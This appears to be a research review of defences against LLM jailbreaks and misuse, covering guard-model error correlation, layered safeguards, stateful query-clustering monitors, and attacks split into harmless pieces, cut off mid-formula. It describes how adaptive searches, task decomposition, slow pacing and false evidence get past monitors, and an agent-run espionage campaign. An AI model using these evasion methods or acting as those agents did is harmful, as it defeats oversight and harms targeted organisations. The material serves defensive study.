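A lower correlation may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge whether the same claims were true, and used probes to read the verdicts from the models' activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. This is because joint misses also depend on each guard's own miss rate, as the formula for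 two guards shows. A defender who accepts a weaker guard for variety can therefore end up with more joint misses.

Agreement among repeated answers from one model is also weak evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed.

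### How far this carries over to safety checks

These studies tested questions with known answers, and some of their numbers have no counterpart in a safety check. A check returns either "block" or "allow", so two checks that are both wrong always agree. The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured can't be used as a joint miss rate, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong.

Having only two verdicts also removes an advantage that panels have elsewhere, because all checks that miss an attack give the same wrong verdict. Liu had models from different developers solve 30 competition mathematics problems separately and chose the most common answer. This was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer from one model. The panel helped because the models' wrong answers differed, and the models never all gave the same one. On ten-option multiple-choice questions,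 they all gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

Guard models may also disagree because they define harm differently. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement among three of them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, both trained on academic lists of harms, scored 0.60. Llama Guard, whose categories follow Meta's usage policy, scored 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two. Combining guards that disagree for this reason may not improve detection of a particular harm, because a guard that flags more copyright violations won't necessarily catch more requests for weapons.

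The benchmarks are a good reason to distrust the 0.1% figure, but they don't provide a replacement, partly because an attacker can look for inputs that every guard misses.

### A stack of seven jailbreak defences

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed directly measured whether safeguards fail together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and pursued 100 harmful goals. Their main attack was an adaptive automated search supplied with the identity of the defence it faced. They ran it three times for each goal, making 300 attempts per layer. A second search used another language model to rewrite each request based on the reply, with about a thirtieth as many tries. They set the adjustable layers to block 1% of ordinary instructions.

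| Layer | Success, main search | Success, second search | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Linear probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies, as in SmoothLLM | 65% | 19% | 20% |
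| Guard model with 8 billion parameters | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provided almost all of the protection against the main search. The vote over altered copies helped a little, and the other five layers made no measurable difference.

The defences ranked differently against the second search, which got past the guard 19% of the time by turning requests into text that the guard classified as harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts still failed, but 78% failed without any added defence, so the guard hardly helped. This comparison may somewhat understate the guard's effect, because the study gave searches against defended models extra tries. The instruction that encourages refusal did best against the second search but had been useless against the main one, so a defender who had tested only the main search would have discarded it.

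The researchers then assembled all seven layers and attacked the whole stack with the main search. The stack let through 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, while the guard alone refused 26. When the layers were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of these prompts. The stack also refused 23 prompts that no layer had refused on its own, because some layers change the prompt or the answer that other layers then work with.

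Without the guard, the other six layers let through 57% of attempts. Counting only the goals that got past every layer in separate attacks would have predicted 47%. Part of this gap probably comes from luck in the searches. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 74% of goals, with a correlation of 0.62. By the formula for two guards, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of goals, so combining results from separate attacks in this way would show some protection even when no layer had been added.

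The 0.62 correlation between two runs of the same attack without any layer is also a useful baseline for the correlations between layers. Among the six layers other than the guard, these ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was clearly above that baseline, so these figures alone don't show that the layers share weaknesses. Adjusting for how easily each goal succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation, so most of it came from some goals being easier than others.

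### When high transfer means a layer does nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested every layer on the same prompts. They ran eight searches, one against each layer and one against the unprotected model, then tried all 800 final prompts, 100 from each search, on every layer. In this extract from the resulting transfer matrix, each row contains prompts developed against one defence, and each column gives their success rate against the defence named at the top.

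| Prompts developed against | Wording filter | Middle probe | Altered copies | Guard | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording filter | 68% | 68% | 58% | 2% | 68% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 73% | 49% | 2% | 73% |
| Altered copies | 74% | 59% | 60% | 1% | 74% |
| Guard | 78% | 77% | 55% | 3% | 78% |
| No defence | 76% | 75% | 54% | 1% | 76% |

Prompts developed against the guard succeeded 78% of the time against the wording filter, and equally often with no added defence (last column). This is more simply explained by the filter having little effect than by the attack transferring from one defence to another. Four of the seven layers blocked few or none of the 800 prompts. The wording filter and the early probe blocked none, the filter for unusual tokens blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30.

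Without the column for the unprotected model, a defender could mistake inactive layers for layers that share a weakness. The remedies differ because an inactive layer may only need a lower threshold or better training data. The middle probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording but none of the prompts that the main search had adapted to it.

A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the attack results were almost the same as without it because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Both models are small and date from 2023, and the study covered only single-message attacks, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems. An unprotected run is still worth including in the test, because it shows which blocked prompts would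 have failed without the defence.

### Why jailbreaks carry over between models

Jailbreaks that transfer between models are a problem when a provider uses several models to check one another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from three families, with ten answers per prompt. They studied when a prompt's strength on one model (its average score for harmful and useful answers) predicts its success on another.

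They compared how the models represent prompts internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity score for two models is the number of neighbour pairs that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. If both models group the same prompts together, the score is high, even if the raw activation values are quite different.

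For very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity does not guarantee protection. In a test of the cause, training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar and increased transfer between them. The proposed explanation is that a jailbreak exploits how a model represents a prompt, so a model that represents the prompt similarly is open to the same exploit.

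This suggests that a close relative of the protected model should not be the only check. But Angell and colleagues tested models that answer requests, and judging a request is a different task. Llama-3-8B caught nearly all of its own jailbreaks when Armstrong and colleagues used it as a judge. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, which a provider can test and update separately from the model.

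### Combining a probe with a text classifier

The best evidence that different kinds of checks complement each other comes from Constitutional Classifiers++. Cunningham and colleagues compared their linear probe with the smaller and larger external text classifiers from their two-stage cascade. On recorded red-teaming attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination. Adding the smaller classifier to the larger one helped only modestly.

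The researchers calibrated every combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more harmless traffic. All three classifiers were trained on largely the same exchanges, which suggests that some of the difference came from the type of evidence. The test probably overstates the combination's performance slightly, because the researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they scored it on, although equal weights did nearly as well.

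Checks that read a model's activations can still make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared two models' probes with the same models' text verdicts, and found that the probes' errors were at least as correlated (0.28) as the verdicts' errors (0.25). The probes shared fewer errors only because they were more accurate. This is consistent with the Anthropic result, which came from pairing a probe with a text classifier, but it suggests that adding a second probe of the same type would help less.

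Average correlation can also fail to show that a check is useful. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models vote on whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running some of each program's tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy on 4–3 decisions rose by 11 percentage points. These are the only decisions that replacing one vote can change. Similarly, when an objection from any layer is enough to block, a layer only adds protection against attacks that every other layer misses.

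### A procedure for the defender

1. Collect attacks that succeed against the unprotected model, using more than one type of search. Set the thresholds so that the whole stack stays within an acceptable false-positive rate on harmless traffic.
2. Run every attack past every check, even if another check has already blocked it, and include a run with no checks. Count the attacks that all the checks miss and compare the result with the product of their separate miss rates. If a test of n independent attacks finds no joint misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attacks.
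3. Remove each layer in turn, readjust the other thresholds to the same overall false-positive rate, and attack the remaining stack again. In the example with r = 0.6, two guards would jointly miss 128 of 2,000 recorded attacks and all three would miss about 99. The third guard catches 1,800 attacks by itself but adds only 29 to what the other two catch, before any readjustment of thresholds.
4. Repeat the removals for each type of attack before discarding a layer, and count the harmless requests that only this layer refuses. Kohli found that removing any one of six of the nine judges improved the panel's accuracy, so a smaller set of checks may be better as well as cheaper.
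5. When two candidate checks are about equally accurate, prefer the one that reads evidence the others don't. A probe adds activations to a stack of text classifiers, and a stateful monitor adds earlier queries to a stack that judges each exchange alone.

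## Linking similar queries across accounts

A search for a jailbreak produces a series of similar failed queries, which a stateful monitor can use to detect the attack. If the monitor groups similar queries from all accounts, an attacker's earlier queries still count after they open a new account.

### Precedents in image recognition

The idea comes from the defence of image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, say, "dog" or "truck". An attacker can often make such a program mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. With black-box access, finding the right change can take many thousands of queries, nearly all of them slight variations of the same picture.

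Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for that sequence. Their detector kept a history for each account and measured the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar earlier ones. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of a set of harmless pictures and assumed that the provider closes an account at each detection. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average, so an attacker would have needed about that many accounts. Both figures equal one detection per 51 queries, which is about as fast as possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries and each new account starts with an empty history.

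*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumed that attackers can get accounts cheaply. Its system kept one record for all accounts and rejected any picture too similar to an earlier one, rather than closing accounts. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and cut their success rate to 0%, even if the attacker continued after the first detection.

Later attacks were much more successful. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four such defences against attacks that adapted to the defence's own rejections. On every dataset, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the extra queries cost only $1 to $18. Making Blacklight's threshold stricter raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack tried against it still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Newer attacks also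 defeated the per-account detector from 2019, using only 2 to 21 accounts. Researchers are still trying to improve these detectors, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that no single measure of similarity suits all attacks.

Sabolić and colleagues point out that text makes the problem harder. An attacker can put the same request in very different words, so the monitor has to compare meanings. Harmless users also often send similar messages, whereas almost nobody except an attacker sends an image classifier a thousand versions of one picture. A text monitor therefore can't block queries just for being similar, and needs a further step to determine what the group of queries is for.

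### How the online monitor works

Brown and colleagues built their monitor for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming in many steps. It targets attackers who split one computer-security task across accounts, but the same design can collect the repeated queries of a search. It processes each request as it arrives.

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the current conversation and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
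2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, e_t. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. **Join or open a cluster.** Each cluster of earlier conversations has a centroid, c_j, which is roughly the average of its members' lists. The monitor calculates the similarity between the new list and every centroid, and keeps the highest value:

   r_t = max over j of (e_t · c_j).

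The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the lists are scaled to length 1, two texts with the same embedding score 1 and unrelated ones score much lower. If r_t reaches a set threshold, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centroid slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. **Collect evidence.** The monitor stores the cluster's suspicious conversations with their scores, removes duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least suspicious.
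5. **Escalate.** The monitor calls a second language model if the new request has a high score of its own, though too low for outright refusal, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence. A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a set total and each passes a minimum.
6. **Read the group.** The second model receives a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious conversations, labelled by session, and decides whether to allow the new request. It is instructed to treat the same harmful step in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or security competitions.

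This example uses invented numbers. A request joins a cluster if their similarity is at least 0.60. A single request goes to review if it scores at least 0.70, and a cluster does if it has three scores of at least 0.30 that total at least 1.20. The service already has one cluster of cooking questions and one of programming questions.

| Request | Account | Closest cluster | Similarity | Suspicion score | Result |
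|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Cooking | 0.34 | 0.45 | Opens a new cluster |
| 2 | B | New cluster | 0.82 | 0.35 | Joins it; scores total 0.80 |
| 3 | C | Programming | 0.71 | 0.05 | Joins the programming cluster |
| 4 | D | New cluster | 0.77 | 0.50 | Joins it; scores total 1.30, so the second model reads the group |

None of the four requests would have triggered a review on its own. The three suspicious ones came from different accounts, so per-account histories would not have connected them either. But the model had already answered requests 1 and 2 by the time the review began. Such a delay does less damage in a search, where most early attempts fail, than in a split task, where every answer may be useful.

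Comparing each new request with cluster centroids rather than every stored conversation keeps the process fast. If a service has a million stored conversations in 10,000 clusters, each new request requires 10,000 comparisons, while regrouping all the conversations from scratch would require about 500 billion.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among many harmless programming and web-browsing conversations, and repeated the test five times with different harmless samples. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

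| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to interrupt about twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of campaigns. However, a campaign counts as caught after one denied request, so these figures don't show how many attacks failed.

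The stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner. With 100 times more harmless traffic, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps at the 85% recall setting, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3% recall. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching each one earlier.

For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to the standard monitor's, because only the rest needed the second model. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

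Harmless traffic is the main obstacle to using this monitor on a large chat service. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as the harmless background grows, and one harmful conversation in about a hundred is still a very high proportion compared with the one exchange in 100,000 in the earlier examples. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. It is therefore better suited to traffic that another filter has narrowed down. For example, a provider could use a lightweight topic classifier to pick out computer-security conversations and cluster only those, which would raise the harmful share and expose fewer users to mistakes.

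### Two months of red-teaming

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They had far more information than a real attacker would, including the suspicion scores and the cluster each request joined. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again.

The exercise exposed two faults in the monitor. First, related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster gathered enough evidence and the review was delayed. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to match each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The repaired monitor removes duplicates, ranks the stored conversations by how suspicious they are and passes only the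 top few to the second model. Brown and colleagues don't report how much each repair improved recall or reduced false positives.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, although it had not been designed to. The red-teamers reused variants of the same attack in new sessions and under new identities, so evidence accumulated. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within the same conversation also raised the flagging rate, but only up to roughly 8,000 tokens. This supports linking queries across conversations instead of giving a monitor more of the current one.

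Some red-teamers tried to mislead the second model with false evidence, and the monitor caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It missed the other 18%. The model that reads the group is also a classifier, and attackers can try to jailbreak it.

### A direct test against iterative attacks

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this monitor against iterative attacks. They chose 35 harmful requests on subjects such as violence, cybercrime and defamation from HarmBench, a public collection. A general-purpose language model judged each query in isolation, and the clustering monitor could block additional queries.

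Their version sends a cluster to the reviewing model as soon as it contains five distinct queries, even if none of them looked suspicious. The model reads up to eight of the queries, starting with any that the first classifier blocked. If it judges the cluster harmful, the monitor blocks every later query that joins it. If it allows the cluster, the monitor sends it for review again each time it roughly doubles in size, so a cluster that reaches 1,000 queries needs only eight reviews.

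| Unmodified attack | Queries allowed per goal | Success without clustering | Success with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after each block | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Separate attempts by a language model, with no refinement | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

The monitor defeats these searches by removing their feedback. Once it has blocked a cluster, every query that falls into that cluster gets the same answer, so the attacker can no longer tell which changes are promising.

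With 35 goals, 9% means three successes. Sabolić and colleagues had mostly picked goals that take a long search, which gives the monitor more similar queries to work with. To check whether this had made the defence look stronger than it is, they ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking on ten easier goals. The attack achieved none of them within 30,000 queries, because the reviewing model flagged each attempt within its first five queries.

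The 9% figure is less reliable, because PAIR achieved about 26% of the goals after some tuning, and 49% with ten times as many queries. The researchers then improved the instructions for the stateless classifier, which reads single queries, and the tuned attack fell to 0% on the 15 goals they retested, with no increase in false positives. Improving the stateless classifier evidently still helps when a stateful one is also in use.

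Attackers who adapted to the clustering regained success rates of up to 100% and did nearly as well against a second clustering design. They could also make the monitor block harmless traffic more often.

The same thing happened with image classifiers, but over a much longer period. A provider can reasonably expect clustering to stop attackers who run published tools unmodified. That makes it worth having, since these attackers are probably the most numerous, but a provider shouldn't rely on clustering alone to stop a skilled team that knows such a monitor is in use.

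Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to a commercial service. The runs that measured attack success contained no harmless traffic, so the reviewing model never had to pick out an attack from a mixed group. An attack counted as successful when the defence let the query through, whether or not a model would have given a useful answer. Only one of the 35 goals concerned chemistry or biology, where providers use some of their strongest classifiers. Sabolić and colleagues also acknowledge that they used general-purpose models with written instructions instead of classifiers trained for the task, and that they didn't measure the cost of storage, delay or reviews. Both defences grouped queries by the similarity of their embeddings, so the results may not apply to defences that link queries in other ways.

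### The cost in false blocks

The clustering monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries even when nobody was trying to make it do so, compared with 0.35% for the single-query classifier alone. On a service with 10 million queries a day, nearly all of them harmless, that would be

0.035 × 10,000,000 = 350,000 wrongful blocks,

instead of 35,000. Anthropic's probe cascade would produce about 5,000. These rates come from different test data, but a seventyfold gap is too large for that to explain away. The true rate on a commercial service would probably be higher than 3.5%, because Sabolić and colleagues removed borderline prompts from their harmless sample.

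Blocking whole clusters magnifies each mistake. A single-query classifier that wrongly flags a harmless question affects one user, but if the reviewing model wrongly flags a cluster that accounts for 1% of the service's traffic, the monitor blocks 100,000 queries a day until someone corrects it.

Changing the similarity threshold, which was 0.6 in the main test, can't remove the problem. Lowering it merges more harmless queries into large clusters, which raises the false-positive rate when the reviewing model flags one of those clusters, while raising it scatters an attack over many small clusters and lets more attacks succeed. Waiting for more than five queries before the first review greatly reduced calls to the reviewing model but left the false-positive rate about the same. Sabolić and colleagues think better instructions for the reviewing model could lower the rate, but leave this for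 future work.

A provider could also examine queries in a flagged cluster more closely instead of blocking them. Brown and colleagues' monitor is closer to this, since its second model uses the group's evidence when deciding on a new request. Reviewing an extra 3.5% of traffic would be reasonable, given that Anthropic's probe already escalates about 5.5%. However, the 0% and 9% success rates came from automatic blocking, and an attacker could also refine queries against the classifier that does the second review.

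### Harmless users who look coordinated

Groups of harmless users can resemble a campaign even when the monitor works as intended. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this for distillation, a different kind of misuse in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. If an attacker spread the 660,000 queries of a Boundary Point Jailbreaking search over the same number of accounts, each would send about 28, which a limit on queries per account would hardly catch.

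Khilar's monitor compares what different accounts ask about and looks for a group of accounts whose topics are jointly unusual for that week. The test used real chat traffic, with IP addresses standing in for accounts. On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none in the earlier development weeks.

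Khilar found that a harmless group running a standard mathematics test from a few accounts triggered the alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. Students with the same homework and companies with automated scripts can produce similar patterns. In Khilar's analysis, a campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week.

A simple bound shows how much this matters. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks. A monitor that detects the campaign with probability D will also raise a false alarm at that group with probability D. Its overall false-alarm rate, α, is therefore at least πD, which gives

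D ≤ α/π.

If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, no monitor that relies on queries alone can detect the campaign more than 5% of the time.

An iterative attack is probably easier to recognise than distillation. Its queries contain a forbidden goal, even if disguised, and a model that reads a group of queries together can look for that goal, whereas Khilar's monitor measures only topics. The harmless groups most likely to be mistaken for an attack come from security researchers who test filters and developers who rerun the same difficult prompts after every software update.

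Scale is a problem in both cases. Campaign accounts made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in Khilar's main tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, every detector either missed too many of them or raised too many false alarms to be usable. A campaign with 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up only 0.05%. Detection improved greatly when Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, for instance from payment or network records. Comparing queries then recovered 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. That result used a threshold chosen with hindsight and a known campaign size, so a provider should expect to recover fewer. It still suggests that providers could use account records to find the first few members of a group and queries to find the rest.

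Defenders can also link sessions by writing style and the use of software tools. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' sessions by the sequence of tools each agent used, how it recovered from errors, and the spelling and punctuation of the prompts. Given one pair of sessions from the same campaign and one unrelated pair, the paper's score ranked the related pair higher 82% of the time. Timing added nothing useful in this test. The researchers didn't test attackers who could see the scores and adapt.

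An accuracy of 82% on such comparisons is too low for automatic action on a large service. A set of 1,000 sessions contains 499,500 pairs, and a campaign of ten sessions accounts for only 45 of them. If 1% of the unrelated pairs scored above the threshold, the monitor would produce about 5,000 false links. The score is more useful for ranking sessions that an investigator already has reason to examine. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that an effective defence against tasks split into harmless parts needs evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between identities.

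### Whose text the monitor keeps

A monitor that compares queries has to keep some record of them. No one can tell in advance which queries will be part of an attack, so the monitor records and compares everyone's traffic, including medical questions, legal drafts and company secrets.

The conflict became public in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic considered retention essential for catching attacks that cannot be detected from a single exchange. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted in its risk report that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

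OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions, and that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately. It previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to address this. The customer's data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds. Axios reported that OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, not the prompts or answers.

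Anthropic changed course the following month, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It now plans to have organisations, rather than Anthropic, keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, in phases that began in autumn 2026.

Both designs make it easier to monitor one customer's interactions over time than to compare different customers. Finding an attack spread over many unrelated accounts requires collecting at least some information from each account in one place. An embedding or a short summary exposes less than the full text, but either can still reveal what a conversation was about. Blacklight stored only one-way hashes instead of the images themselves. These are short codes from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original. That works for near-identical images, but ordinary hashes would not match two requests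 that express the same idea in different words.

A provider can still limit what it keeps. The monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested stored at most 256 queries per cluster, plus the centroid. In their second design, the reviewing model read only summaries of the queries, and this also held unmodified Boundary Point Jailbreaking to 0%. The first classifier still had to read every query in full, and another model had to summarise it.

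A retention period of one day would be enough to stop an unmodified search. Suppose a monitor reviewed any cluster that reached five similar queries and deleted its clusters every night. An attacker who stopped at four queries a day would need about 450 years to send 660,000 queries to one cluster. Keeping everyone's text for 30 days can therefore be justified only by the need to catch slower or better-hidden campaigns, and the evidence for clustering is weakest against those.

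## Detecting harmful tasks split into harmless requests

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that other people make for ordinary reasons. Each answer is allowed on its own, so even a perfect output classifier would release all of them. Lowering the classifier's threshold would not solve this, because it would also refuse ordinary users who make the same requests. Clustering monitors can miss the attack too, because they rely on the similar queries that a jailbreak search almost inevitably produces, and the requests in a decomposition attack need not resemble each other.

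*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Models also do these tasks for honest applicants.

The same paper measures how much splitting a task helps. The attacker has a weak model that answers anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The gain from the strong model, called misuse uplift, is

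Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of the tasks in set T that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. To measure it, the researchers needed questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse and less guarded strong models can answer. Only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates passed all the filters.

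GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best of four conventional jailbreaks. The questions were multiple-choice, so the weak model that assembled the answers could have guessed some correctly, and the real uplift is smaller than the increase from 1.3% to 50.6%. Conventional jailbreaks did better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less. Splitting therefore seems to matter most against the best-defended models.

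A linear probe may not help much either, because Llama-3-8B's activations for the split requests were mostly close to those for harmless biology questions. Its activations for jailbreak prompts were close to those for the refused questions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's software tracked the overall plan and gave Claude one technical task at a time, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

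Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and says it was able to do so because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.) The agents also read far more data than they wrote, which suggested to the investigators that the agents were analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

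The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The case is a good reason to monitor how an account behaves as well as what it asks for. But an attacker can avoid attention by working more slowly, though this loses some of the benefit of automation. Detection also came too late to prevent every break-in. Anthropic doesn't state how many accounts the group used or how long it had been active, so we can't estimate from this case how many similar campaigns go unnoticed.

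### Monitors that follow one conversation

If all the pieces arrive in one conversation, a monitor can judge them together. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor. After each new message, a language model reads the requests so far and estimates the probability that they together serve a harmful goal. They also published DecomposedHarm, a collection of split tasks with harmless counterparts.

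*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used the collection and the monitor's instructions in a new test. The test had 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks. A small open model, Gemma 4 26B, played the agent and simulated the results of its tools. In a harder version, the researchers mixed unrelated harmless requests in with those from the harmful tasks.

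They also measured when each monitor raised its first alarm. In one of their examples, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and passes stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have nothing to go on, and one at message 71 would be too late. They therefore defined a harm window,

W = [E, O_exec],

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and O_exec is the step that achieves the attacker's goal. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor too, at thresholds that flagged up to 10% of the harmless tasks.

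| What the monitor judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| All user and tool messages so far, with Yueh-Han and colleagues' basic instructions | 94% | 14% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 26% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another call has extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

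Reading the history clearly helps, since the monitors that did so missed about 5 to 7% of harmful tasks instead of 22%. Most of the badly timed alarms were early, usually because the agent had taken a preparatory step that did no harm by itself. A provider might accept early alarms because they still stop the attack. But the subject alone triggers some of them. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge its actions still flagged 28 to 48% of conversations on most of the models tested.

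A 10% false-alarm rate on harmless tasks is far too high for automatic blocking. The timing figures are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered Gemma's timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

In the first row of the table, a monitor that was given one message at a time caught 78% of the harmful tasks, so many of them must have contained a step that looked harmful by itself, like the fraudulent email. An attacker who splits a task more carefully would leave less to detect, which is a reason for caution about the whole test.

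*One Turn Too Late* (2026) defines a monitor's goal more precisely as finding the earliest turn at which the next answer would give the user enough information to act harmfully. This suits ordinary question-and-answer services, where the danger is what the user learns and there may be no harmful action to observe. But any monitor that follows only one conversation has no record of the earlier requests when the attacker starts a new one.

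### Matching requests without account labels

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, designed a monitor that receives all users' requests in a single stream, without accounts, sessions or network addresses to identify who sent them. The pieces of a split task may have little in common, so an ordinary embedding model would not place them together, and the researchers trained one to do so.

They collected 8,681 harmful tasks, which three language models had split into pieces, along with about 250,000 harmless tasks split in the same way and 600,000 unrelated harmless requests. They used 80% of this collection for training and kept the rest for setting thresholds and testing. For a harmful request i with embedding z_i, training minimises

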